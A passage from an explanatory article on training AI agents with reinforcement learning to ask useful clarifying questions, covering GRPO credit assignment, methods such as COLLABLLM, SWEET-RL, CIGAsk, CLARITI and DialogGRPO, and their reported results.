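GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this approach. It samples several rollouts for the same request and scores each one against the others. For $N$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, give the advantage of rollout $i$ as

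$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

A positive advantage means the rollout did better than the group's average. The algorithm makes every token the model wrote in that rollout more probable, and makes the tokens it wrote in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits how much one update can change the policy.

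Suppose the user wants fiscal quarters, and four rollouts go as follows.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks "Calendar or fiscal?" and delivers the right report | 1 | +1 |
| Asks what colour the charts should be, then happens to guess fiscal | 1 | +1 |
| Asks "Calendar or fiscal?" but gets the totals wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses calendar without asking | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The question about colours becomes more probable because a lucky guess followed it. The good question gets +1 in one rollout and −1 in another, so it gains nothing in this group. Some versions of GRPO calculate the standard deviation differently, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, but that would only change the advantages to about ±0.87.

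### What averaging can fix

Luck should even out over many rollouts. Say the agent gets the report right 80% of the time when it knows which quarters the user wants. If it doesn't ask, it picks the right quarters half the time, so it succeeds 40% of the time. With about ten rollouts that include the good question and ten that don't, this 40-point gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from noise.

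In a long task, many other things can go wrong, so a good question may make less difference to the final result. If it raises the success rate from 40% to only 45%, the same test takes about 780 rollouts of each kind. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that agents' rollouts usually run from ten to more than a hundred turns, and that in one programming set-up they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At that length, the test's 1,560 rollouts would take about 200 million tokens. Training can pool evidence from similar requests, so a developer wouldn't need that many rollouts for each request, but the signal about any single early question is still weak.

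Averaging also can't help with questions the model never asks. If it asks about quarters with probability 0.05, then about two thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no such question, so GRPO can't compare asking with not asking. When one rollout in eight does ask, and is the only one to succeed, its advantage is +2.65, while the others get −0.38. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but only once the model happens to ask. This need for comparisons is one reason developers often sample far more rollouts per request with GRPO than with other methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

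If questions carry no penalty, the agent may also learn to ask too many. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) warn that it could ask forever, because each answer makes a correct result more likely. They suggest multiplying the reward by $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one question reduces a reward of 1 to 0.9. But the penalty is the same for useful and useless questions, and their training method also credits every turn in a conversation equally.

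Crude credit can still teach a lot. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised a small model's success rate on simulated household chores from 4% to 70%. Their own method, which also compares each step with steps taken in similar situations in other rollouts, reached 91%. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic, a second model that estimates before each turn and each token how well things will go from that point. With a larger model, the method reached 96% on the same chores. None of these chores involves a user who could answer questions, so the tests didn't measure whether an agent would learn to ask them.

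### Simulating the next few turns

In COLLABLLM, Wu and colleagues score a reply by having the model and a simulated user continue the conversation several times from the same point. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation, the score of the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

The score for a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

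$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t, g) - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big) + J(t).$$

$S$ compares the result with a reference solution, the middle term is the penalty for long conversations, and $J$ is the judge model's rating, from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues used three continuations for each reply. Suppose "Calendar or fiscal?" leads to two right reports and one wrong one, while the question about colours leads to two wrong reports and one that is right by luck. If we ignore the penalty and the judge, the good question scores 0.67 and the useless one 0.33. The wrong report now lowers the good question's score, but not below the useless question's.

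To save computation, each continuation runs for at most $w$ further turns, and Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$. They illustrate the difference with a request for code that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that included steps the user hadn't asked for, while another asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero when compared with the reference solution, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran for two more turns, the question scored much higher. But a two-turn window would miss any benefit that a question brings ten turns later.

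The penalty rate $\lambda$ was 0.0005 for code and maths and 0.0001 for document editing. At the higher rate, 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct maths answer. The penalty was capped at 1, so for code and maths, tokens beyond 2,000 did not reduce the reward further.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with simulated users. The trained version used online DPO, in which the model generates new replies for comparison throughout training. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches that of a target document.

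| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% of tests passed) | Maths (% correct) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Trained on simulated continuations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model, with absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. They also report that a judge model rated the conversations 46.3% more interactive, but we'd expect that score to rise because the training reward included a similar rating. A separate comparison on document editing is better evidence that looking ahead matters, because rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward had the same components.

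The model also got somewhat better at judging when to ask in a task it hadn't trained on. After training only on code, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions about short passages and 28% of clear ones. The original model did so on about 16% and 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each write a document with one of the three versions. Each person had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. Compared with the original model, the trained version increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted version, which frequently asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. The study didn't test which of the trained assistant's questions improved the documents.

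### A critic that can see the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores each turn with a critic that has information the agent lacks. In one task, the agent writes a short Python function from a vague description. It can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated user, who sees the reference code and answers questions about it in plain language. The reward is 1 or 0, depending on ten hidden tests. In another task, the agent designs a web page, and the simulated user describes how each draft differs from the target.

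During training, the critic sees this hidden reference solution, $c$. It estimates the advantage of each action $a_t$ given what the agent has observed, $o_t$:

$$A(o_t, a_t, c) = Q(o_t, a_t, c) - V(o_t, c).$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward before the agent acts, and $Q$ is the expected reward after it takes that action. A critic given a reference report built on fiscal quarters can identify that "Calendar or fiscal?" addresses something the agent needs and that the question about chart colours doesn't. It can do this before the agent gets the totals right or wrong.

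Zhou and colleagues train the critic on pairs of complete interactions, without labels for individual turns. The critic learns to score turns so that the more successful interaction in each pair scores higher. They then use the turn scores to train the agent, which has no access to the reference. They report that success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with other multi-turn methods, and that a Llama 3.1 8B agent matched or beat GPT-4o.

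A critic that is given the hidden answer can still give a high score to a lucky guess. If the user wants fiscal quarters, for example, an agent can score well by producing a fiscal report without asking. The training data therefore needs similar requests with different hidden answers, so that the same guess is sometimes wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained on conversations collected in advance from an untrained agent, so the critic could learn only from the kinds of question that agent already asked.

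### Points along the way

In some tasks, a program can award points as the work progresses. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight such environments with simulated users. In one, the agent has to find out the user's travel preferences, and in another it must guess what the user is thinking of.

Qian and colleagues found that training quickly collapsed when they credited each turn with only the points it earned itself. A clarifying question often earns no points, even if it makes later success possible. They calculated a turn's advantage by subtracting the group's average total reward from the turn's own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. If the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, a question that earns 0 gets an advantage of −1, even in a successful rollout.

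They then compared two ways of scoring a whole interaction with turn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{early}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t.$$

The second gives more credit for early progress. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a point is worth 0.9 on the second turn and about 0.66 on the fifth. When every turn received equal credit, giving early progress a higher score raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average across all eight environments from 0.508 to 0.565, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.466 to 0.527. More complicated ways of dividing credit between turns didn't improve on these averages.

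Qian and colleagues explain that one method gave every turn without points the same credit, so it couldn't distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one. Another gave more credit to turns shortly before a reward, which undervalued a crucial question at the start.

The gains were also small in the environment that most directly tests clarifying questions, which Qian and colleagues did not use for training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.74 before training and 1.81 after training with the scoring method that did best on average. After training with the plain sum, it scored 1.72. With only 40 test tasks, these differences may be noise.

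The trained models first learned to imitate conversations by GPT-4o. Models that skipped this step stopped improving early. That fits the difficulty of teaching a model to ask questions when it rarely asks any, since imitation gives the model some useful behaviour for reinforcement learning to reward.

### Measuring what the reply changed

Another approach scores a question by its answer's effect on the model. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes two methods of this kind. IGPO, which Guoqing Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 for search agents, rewards a turn by how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. If asking "Calendar or fiscal?" raises the probability of the right report from 0.3 to 0.9, the question gets a reward of 0.6, regardless of what happens later. The colour question gets almost no reward because it barely changes that probability.

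InfoPO, which Fanqi Kong and colleagues proposed in 2026, rewards a turn according to how much the user's feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. As described in the paper, this reward doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it could also reward the wrong questions, because hearing that the charts should be blue changes the agent's actions too. Zhang's survey warns against treating information gain as the same as a turn's causal contribution to the result.

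Both methods take their measurements from the model that is being trained. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026) argues that the reward then drifts as the model changes, and its own method, CIGAsk, measures with a frozen copy instead. If $y^*$ is the right answer, $h$ the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u$, and $h \setminus u$ the same conversation with the reply removed, the question that prompted the reply earns

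$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u).$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability according to the frozen copy. If the reply "fiscal" triples the probability of the right answer, IG is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The researchers limit IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so this question earns 0.33. Unlike the value of information, this reward does not depend on how bad a wrong answer would be for the user.

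CIGAsk also adds a signed bonus at the end of each rollout, using labels that show whether each request is ambiguous.

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares only rollouts of the same request, so only the gap in bonus between asking and not asking matters. That gap is 0.6 for ambiguous requests but 0.3 for clear ones, because staying silent on a clear request earns no bonus. Before the scores are normalised, the bonus therefore penalises under-asking twice as heavily as over-asking.

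The method then calculates two advantages. One is based on the final reward plus the bonus and applies to the whole rollout, as in GRPO. The other compares the IG rewards of questions in the same group and applies only to the agent's questions. Suppose that, in the four rollouts from before, the answer "fiscal" triples the probability of the right report and the answer about colours barely changes it.

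| Rollout | GRPO advantage | CIGAsk advantage at the question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good question, right report | +1 | +1.66 |
| Useless question, lucky guess | +1 | −0.46 |
| Good question, botched report | −1 | +0.20 |
| No question, wrong guess | −1 | −1.39 (whole rollout) |

Training now discourages the useless question despite the lucky guess, and slightly encourages the good question despite the botched report.

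The IG part only compares questions with one another. If just one rollout in a group contains a question, that question's IG equals the average, so its IG advantage is zero. IG can therefore teach the model which question is better, but getting the model to ask at all depends more on the bonus.

### How well CIGAsk works

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. GPT-4o played the user. It was told what the user meant, but had instructions to answer only the one thing asked and to push back on vague questions. In one example, the user wanted the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table covered both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted asked "Could you provide more context?", got no new information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

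The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate about 1,300 conversations, then ran up to 300 steps of reinforcement learning with five rollouts per request. The table's F1 scores measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the final answers match the reference answers. The last two columns give the percentages of ambiguous and clear requests for which the model asked a clarifying question.

| Version | F1, all requests | F1 after asking | Asks if ambiguous (%) | Asks if clear (%) |
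|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always asks first | 0.18 | 0.18 | 100 | 100 |
| ReAct prompt | 0.48 | 0.42 | 33 | 41 |
| Imitation only | 0.58 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without IG or bonus | 0.68 | 0.66 | 9 | 4 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.74 | 0.73 | 17 | 4 |
| CIGAsk without IG | 0.74 | 0.70 | 76 | 17 |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 0.77 | 87 | 26 |
| CIGAsk, IG from the changing model | 0.61 | 0.36 | 23 | 10 |

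The prompted ReAct agent asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones, so it was poor at judging when to ask. With a reward only for the final answer, the model improved its answers but asked about just 9% of ambiguous requests. It started from a policy that never asked and had only five rollouts per request to discover that asking helped, so a longer run with more exploration might have done better.

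The bonus reward had the biggest effect on how often the model asked about ambiguous requests. Without it, the model's attempts to ask also failed about twice as often, sometimes because the model wrote the user's answer itself instead of waiting for a reply. The IG reward mostly improved the model's answers after it asked a question. With the smaller 3B model, removing IG reduced the F1 score of those answers to almost zero.

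Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so asking about 26% of the clear ones produces many unnecessary questions. At these rates, about 60% of the requests that prompted a question were clear. The rates depend on the model. With Gemma 2 9B, the same method asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so about one in six of the requests that prompted a question would be clear.

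Every result comes from a single training run, and the scores are sensitive to the size of the bonus. Changing it from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 by about 0.09, more than removing either of the added rewards did. The drops in F1 from removing a reward are therefore weak evidence that both rewards are necessary. The bonus's effect on the rate of asking, 87% versus 17%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

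CIGAsk also depends on the simulated user's replies. With a 7B model as the user, the results were almost the same as with GPT-4o. With a 3B model, F1 fell to 0.68, and the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In eight cases that the researchers checked by hand, the 7B user's answers always matched its hidden intent, but the 3B user's answers matched only once. When an agent asks a good question and gets the wrong answer, the IG reward can penalize it for asking.

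### What real conversations don't provide

The finished agents don't need this extra information, but needing it during training becomes a problem when a developer wants to train on new kinds of work or on conversations with real users.

Wu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, IGPO and CIGAsk all need a known right answer and simulated users with hidden information. Wu and colleagues' prompt for document editing includes the finished document the user is supposed to want. A real person who asks for a quarterly report doesn't supply the finished report in advance. A company could treat the version the user finally accepts as the right answer, but if people accept reports without checking them, training will reinforce whatever questions or guesses came before.

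The ambiguity labels are even harder to get outside a benchmark. An annotator who sees only "the quarterly report" can't tell whether the company's fiscal year starts in July, when the question is pointless, or in February, when it matters. CIGAsk's bonus would reward the agent for asking in both cases if the request were labeled "ambiguous". The researchers suggest replacing the labels with an estimate based on how much the model's sampled answers disagree, but the estimate would ignore the stakes. The bonus also moves a rule about when to ask from the harness into the reward, so the strongest result here doesn't come purely from end-to-end training.

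Real conversations also can't be rewound. In an example from Zhang, an unrecorded factor determines whether an agent takes a certain action, and every attempt succeeds. The records are equally consistent with the action raising the average reward by half a point and with it lowering the average by half a point. Similarly, if an agent asks only certain users about quarters, and all of them end up satisfied, the logs alone can't show whether asking helped. Zhang shows that a developer who can return to exactly the same state and try both actions can compare them fairly. Wu and colleagues can approximate this by continuing the same conversation with a simulated user from different replies. With real users, a company could randomly choose whether to ask when both options are reasonable, as NJFun's designers did, but some people would then have to answer questions they didn't need.

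## Do agents trained this way ask better questions?

The evidence that training can teach models which questions to ask is strong. The evidence that it teaches them whether to ask is mixed, since a model that judges this well on one kind of request can do much worse on another. The evidence that it teaches them when to stop is weakest, because few experiments train that decision.

### What to ask

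Pranav M R and colleagues hid details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded an assistant for the share it recovered. They used 479 descriptions with at least 20 details each, and hid between 1 and 15 of them. One request, for example, mentioned a yellow caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it or the blue sky behind it. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

During training, the assistant had to ask exactly one question for each hidden detail, so it could increase its reward only by asking better questions or using the answers better. Every turn in a rollout got the same credit, as in GRPO, but the researchers compared 32 rollouts of each request, and the version they selected had learned from about 56,000 rollouts. Equal credit probably worked better here than it would for a quarterly report, which may be simply right or wrong, because each recovered detail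 added to the reward.

Scoring only the final description still rewards the assistant for the value of its questions. Suppose it would recover 20% of the hidden details without asking anything, 50% after its first question and 60% after its second. The questions are worth 30 and 10 points, and their total of 40 is the final score minus the starting score. The questions can't change the starting score, so raising the final score means raising their total value. This assumes the assistant uses the answers well.

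The table gives the percentage of hidden details recovered in 78 test requests. The simulated user in these tests was patient and answered every question.

| Version | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2 | 76.4 |

Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so the assistant had not simply become better at guessing. Asking questions added 13 points for the untrained model and 65 for the model trained with patient users.

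Some of this gain came from longer exchanges. The simulated user was supposed to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the patient-trained model revealed two or more hidden details. Most of the details came out when the model asked about a general topic, such as the background, and the user volunteered only 1% of them. When the researchers adjusted for the number and length of the questions and answers and the length of the final description, the model's advantage fell from about 51 points to 28. That adjustment may go too far, because a good question should draw out a fuller answer.

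### Trying the questions on people

The researchers also ran a preregistered study with people. The results cover 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a person saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for an image generator to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The system then generated one image. Each person did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the patient-trained one.

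| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity scores compare numerical representations of the results with those of the original description and photograph. With the trained model, people answered about two fewer questions and finished about a minute and a half sooner, even though they read and wrote more. The gains in similarity over their first prompt were about twice as large. The trained model's advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but there was no significant difference when they answered one or none, which again suggests that the questions caused the improvement.

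This is good evidence that training on simulated conversations can improve questions for real people. But the gains in similarity are small in absolute terms, and they don't show whether people preferred the images. Participants also had the photograph in view throughout, so they could always see the answer.

That may explain why the trained model's style of question worked. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones, such as what specific details the background should include. Someone looking at a photograph can answer that easily. A finance agent that asked "What specific details should the report include?" might never find out about fiscal quarters, because the user may not realise the agent needs to know about them.

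### Which facts matter to a programmer

Software problems allow a more direct test of whether a question is about something useful, because a program can check the finished repair. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which missing facts matter most. They sorted the information missing from 112 vague problem reports into six categories, such as error messages, steps to reproduce the fault, and software versions. Then they had GPT-5 remove one to three categories of information from complete reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened reports. The agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the complete reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

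To compare the categories, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the information that each report still contained. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input changes it in combination with the others. Scaled to add up to 1, the importance of each category was:

- 0.34 for information about the error
- 0.18 for details of how to implement the repair
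- 0.16 for software versions and settings
- 0.14 for steps to reproduce the fault
- 0.11 for the expected behaviour
- 0.07 for outside references

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking. They also argue that the facts people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. In one place, 65% of the vague reports lack error information and 33% lack the expected behaviour; in another, the percentages are swapped. If the first version is right, the most important category is also the one people most often leave out.

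Users also have to be able to answer the questions. The researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 nano, write questions about 500 incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a test, while questions about a program's internal workings were often unanswerable. When the models asked more questions, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success levelled off. This measure of answerability is approximate, because real users may know more or less than they wrote in the complete report.

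Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask questions before a separate coding agent started work. It first imitated 3,000 examples, then learned by reinforcement learning from another 1,000 reports. The reward for a set of questions was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

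The first of the four terms is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. The second falls when questions resemble one another or those written for other reports. The third is the share of questions that are answerable, and the fourth is the average importance of the categories they ask about. The terms are scored in order, and a set of questions that falls below a threshold on one term gets no reward for that term or any later one. This stops the model from scoring well on answerability by asking about facts it already has.

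The table shows how well the same coding agent performed when different models asked the questions. A simulated user answered them from the complete report. The main comparison used 250 problems.

| Source of questions | Problems solved (%) | Questions per problem | Answerable (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 37 |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2 | 1.5 | 38 |
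| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 2.5 | 34 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0 | 2.2 | 39 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37 |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6 | 0 | – |

CLARITI asked about 40% fewer questions than GPT-5 and solved three more problems, though that difference could easily be chance. It recovered three quarters of the success the agent had lost to missing information. About 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

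One bug report was about unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked whether the spaces came from a particular mechanism inside the typesetting program, which an ordinary user is unlikely to know.

It's less clear why the full reward worked. The researchers say that without the answerability reward, unanswerable questions cluttered the agent's instructions and stopped it from improving. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as often as those from the version trained without that reward, and the agent solved 29.6% of the problems with them, compared with 24.4%. The imitation-only version asked a higher share of answerable questions than the full CLARITI but hardly helped the agent. These scores therefore don't measure something that affects how well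 the coding agent performs.

CLARITI also wasn't trained end to end. The researchers considered rewarding it for solved problems, but each set of questions would have required another run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps. They used their measurements of importance and answerability as a substitute that took less compute. CLARITI is also separate from the agent that does the work, so developers could inspect or replace it, as Sun recommends, although its weights still determine what it asks.

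### Rewarding a question for finding something hidden

A simpler reward can improve questions too. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses writing tasks adapted from ones that professionals in 25 fields described. The assistant saw the objective and background facts, but not the recommended procedure or required format. It could ask a simulated expert up to five questions. Each question earned 1 point if the expert needed any hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

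The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward and always had GPT-4o write the final document. A judge model scored what share of the requirements each document met. The average share was 0.50 with the untrained model's questions and 0.65 with the trained model's.

A question can uncover hidden text without being a good question for the user. When planning maths lessons for seven-year-olds, the trained model asked how it could create a flexible lesson plan that adapts to the students' engagement. A teacher might reasonably reply that this is what they wanted the assistant to work out. The question could still earn the point, because the hidden text included instructions for doing the task.

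Three annotators compared 30 pairs of questions, each with one from the trained model and one from OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's question in 62% of cases and o3-mini's in 20%. But the researchers had told them to favour questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session rather than clarify details. The annotators also preferred outlines based on the trained model's questions, by 50% to 22%. This result is more relevant to goal elicitation because they judged the outlines partly on whether they met the hidden requirements.

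### Whether to ask

The best results on whether to ask come from Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They selected 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant that contained all the information needed for a good answer, then made two vaguer versions of each. For "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", the first was "Work on this article" with the same details about format and focus, and the second was just "Help me work on this article".

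Seven untrained models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about at most 11% of the vague requests. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked a question before and after training, on 250 requests of each type. The uncertainty method estimates the benefit of possible questions while the model is running.

| Version | Task unclear (%) | Task and details unclear (%) | Complete request (%) |
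|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Uncertainty method | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| Trained by imitation | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The prompt made the model ask more often about every kind of request, so it did little to improve the model's judgement about when to ask. Both trained versions could tell vague requests from complete ones. If half of all requests were vague, about 95% of the requests the DialogGRPO version asked about would be vague.

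DialogGRPO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Before training, a stronger model that can see the missing information writes several possible questions for each point in a conversation. A simulated user answers them, and the researchers map where each question leads. They then score each question on the information it uncovers immediately and on how well the conversation can end from there. The model they are training learns to write the higher-scoring questions without running any new conversations.

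The learned judgement didn't transfer well to AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, some of which have more than one correct answer. The model asked for clarification on 1.1% of the ambiguous questions before training and 16.3% afterwards, which is still far below 88%. Gemma3-27B, another model trained the same way, asked for clarification on 34.4%.

The original test was also fairly easy, because its complete requests had passed a filter for completeness, while its vaguest ones were often only five to ten tokens long. Real requests often fall in between, with several details missing but only one that matters. The test counts asking as correct whenever information is missing, whether or not the answer would affect the result.

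*SpeakRL* gives weaker evidence, even though its method is meant to teach a model when to ask. Its reward combines a format score, for using the special markers correctly, with a judge model's rating of the question. The model gets the full format score only if its output contains a question, so it can't get that score when it correctly decides not to ask. The reward also has no penalty for unnecessary questions.

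Training made Qwen2.5 7B more useful. In simulated conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and the like, it completed 46.2% of the tasks, up from 25.6% before training. The average conversation also got shorter, from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the training didn't simply teach it to keep asking questions. But the training data and the test came from the same part of an existing dataset, so it's hard to tell how well the skill would carry over to other tasks.

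### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

Three of these studies compared reinforcement learning with simpler kinds of training. Each row of the table uses a different measure, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing, score out of 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 |
| Booking, tasks completed (%) | 25.6 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 46.2 |
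| Vaguest requests, asked about (%) | 2.0 | 85.6 | – | 91.2 |

Huang and colleagues found that training a model by imitation made its questions slightly worse. The example conversations were generated by another model that had access to the hidden requirements, so the trained model may have copied the style of the questions without learning how to tell what was missing.

Imitation worked much better for Zhang and colleagues, who trained only on the conversations with the highest rewards. In the booking tests, training on preference pairs did about as well as reinforcement learning, and the difference of 0.4 points is well within the variation between runs. Each pair contrasted a conversation that succeeded because the agent asked a clarifying question with one that failed because it never asked.

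These comparisons suggest that information about which questions lead to good results matters more than the training algorithm. DialogGRPO is close to imitation. It weights each example question by $e^{\hat{A}/\beta}$, where $\hat{A}$ is the question's advantage over the alternatives and $\beta$ controls how selective the training is. With $\beta = 1$, a question with an advantage of +1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1, but the model learns to imitate both to some degree.

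This supports the view that asking is a learnable skill, but it doesn't show that a model must learn it by trial and error. A developer might get most of the benefit for less money by training the model on good examples of successful and failed conversations.

### When to stop

Pranav M R and colleagues fixed the number of questions in training, so their models weren't trained to decide whether to ask another. In a separate test, the models could stop at any point, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details.

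The trained models stopped asking questions too soon. With a patient user, one question per hidden detail came to about 8.6 questions on average. When the models could choose when to stop, the one trained with patient users asked about 6.7, and the one trained with impatient users asked about 3.8. Across patient and impatient users, letting the trained models choose when to stop reduced the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, the remaining differences weren't significant. The models therefore seem to have recovered less because they asked fewer questions, while the quality of their questions stayed about the same.

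Letting the models choose when to stop during training wouldn't be enough by itself, because the reward had no penalty for asking.

The researchers did train one version with users who might lose patience. If the user would answer at most $B$ questions, the probability that they answered $b$ or fewer was

$$P(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

With a limit of eight questions, for example, the user would answer four or fewer about 35% of the time. The researchers expected this to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first, but training with impatient users had no clear benefit. When they tested both versions with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

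The study with people didn't test whether the assistants could decide when to stop asking, which the models had done badly in simulation. Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them or they reached 15 questions.

CLARITI chose how many questions to ask, but had to ask them all at once. Its reward is based on proportions and averages, so adding a weak question lowers the score. This gives the model a reason to keep its list short. In one case, it asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. But one excellent question can score as high as three equally good ones, even if the agent needs all three answers. The reward also doesn't depend on how much work the questions create for the user.

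### Using the answer

An agent can ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder did this when it searched for files that the user had already named. Most of these studies can't show whether training fixes the problem. Vijayvargiya and colleagues always gave the answers to the same coding agent, and Huang and colleagues always gave them to GPT-4o. This is a sensible way to compare questions, but it means training can't improve how the answers are used.

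Zhang and colleagues trained a single model to ask questions and to answer requests. They measured how well its final answers covered the user's requirements, with a penalty for unsupported assumptions. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 on requests where only the task was unclear. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything.

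The training must therefore have improved the answers in some way unrelated to asking. The gain was 0.16 on complete requests and 0.15 on requests where only the task was unclear, so better questions may have contributed little to the answers in the latter case. The gain of 0.29 on the vaguest requests was large enough that recovering missing information probably helped.

The photograph experiment rules out better guessing as the explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from better questions or better use of the replies, because the same model asked the questions and wrote the description. Researchers could test this by giving the trained and untrained models the same finished conversation and comparing the descriptions they write from it.

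## When should a long-running agent stop to check in?

A long-running agent can ask a question at any point. At the start it doesn't know what it will find, but if it waits, it will have built on its guesses by the time it asks. If the agent preparing the quarterly report leaves the subsidiary with the different year-end until last, it may have to redo totals that took an hour to assemble.

### Gaps that appear during the work

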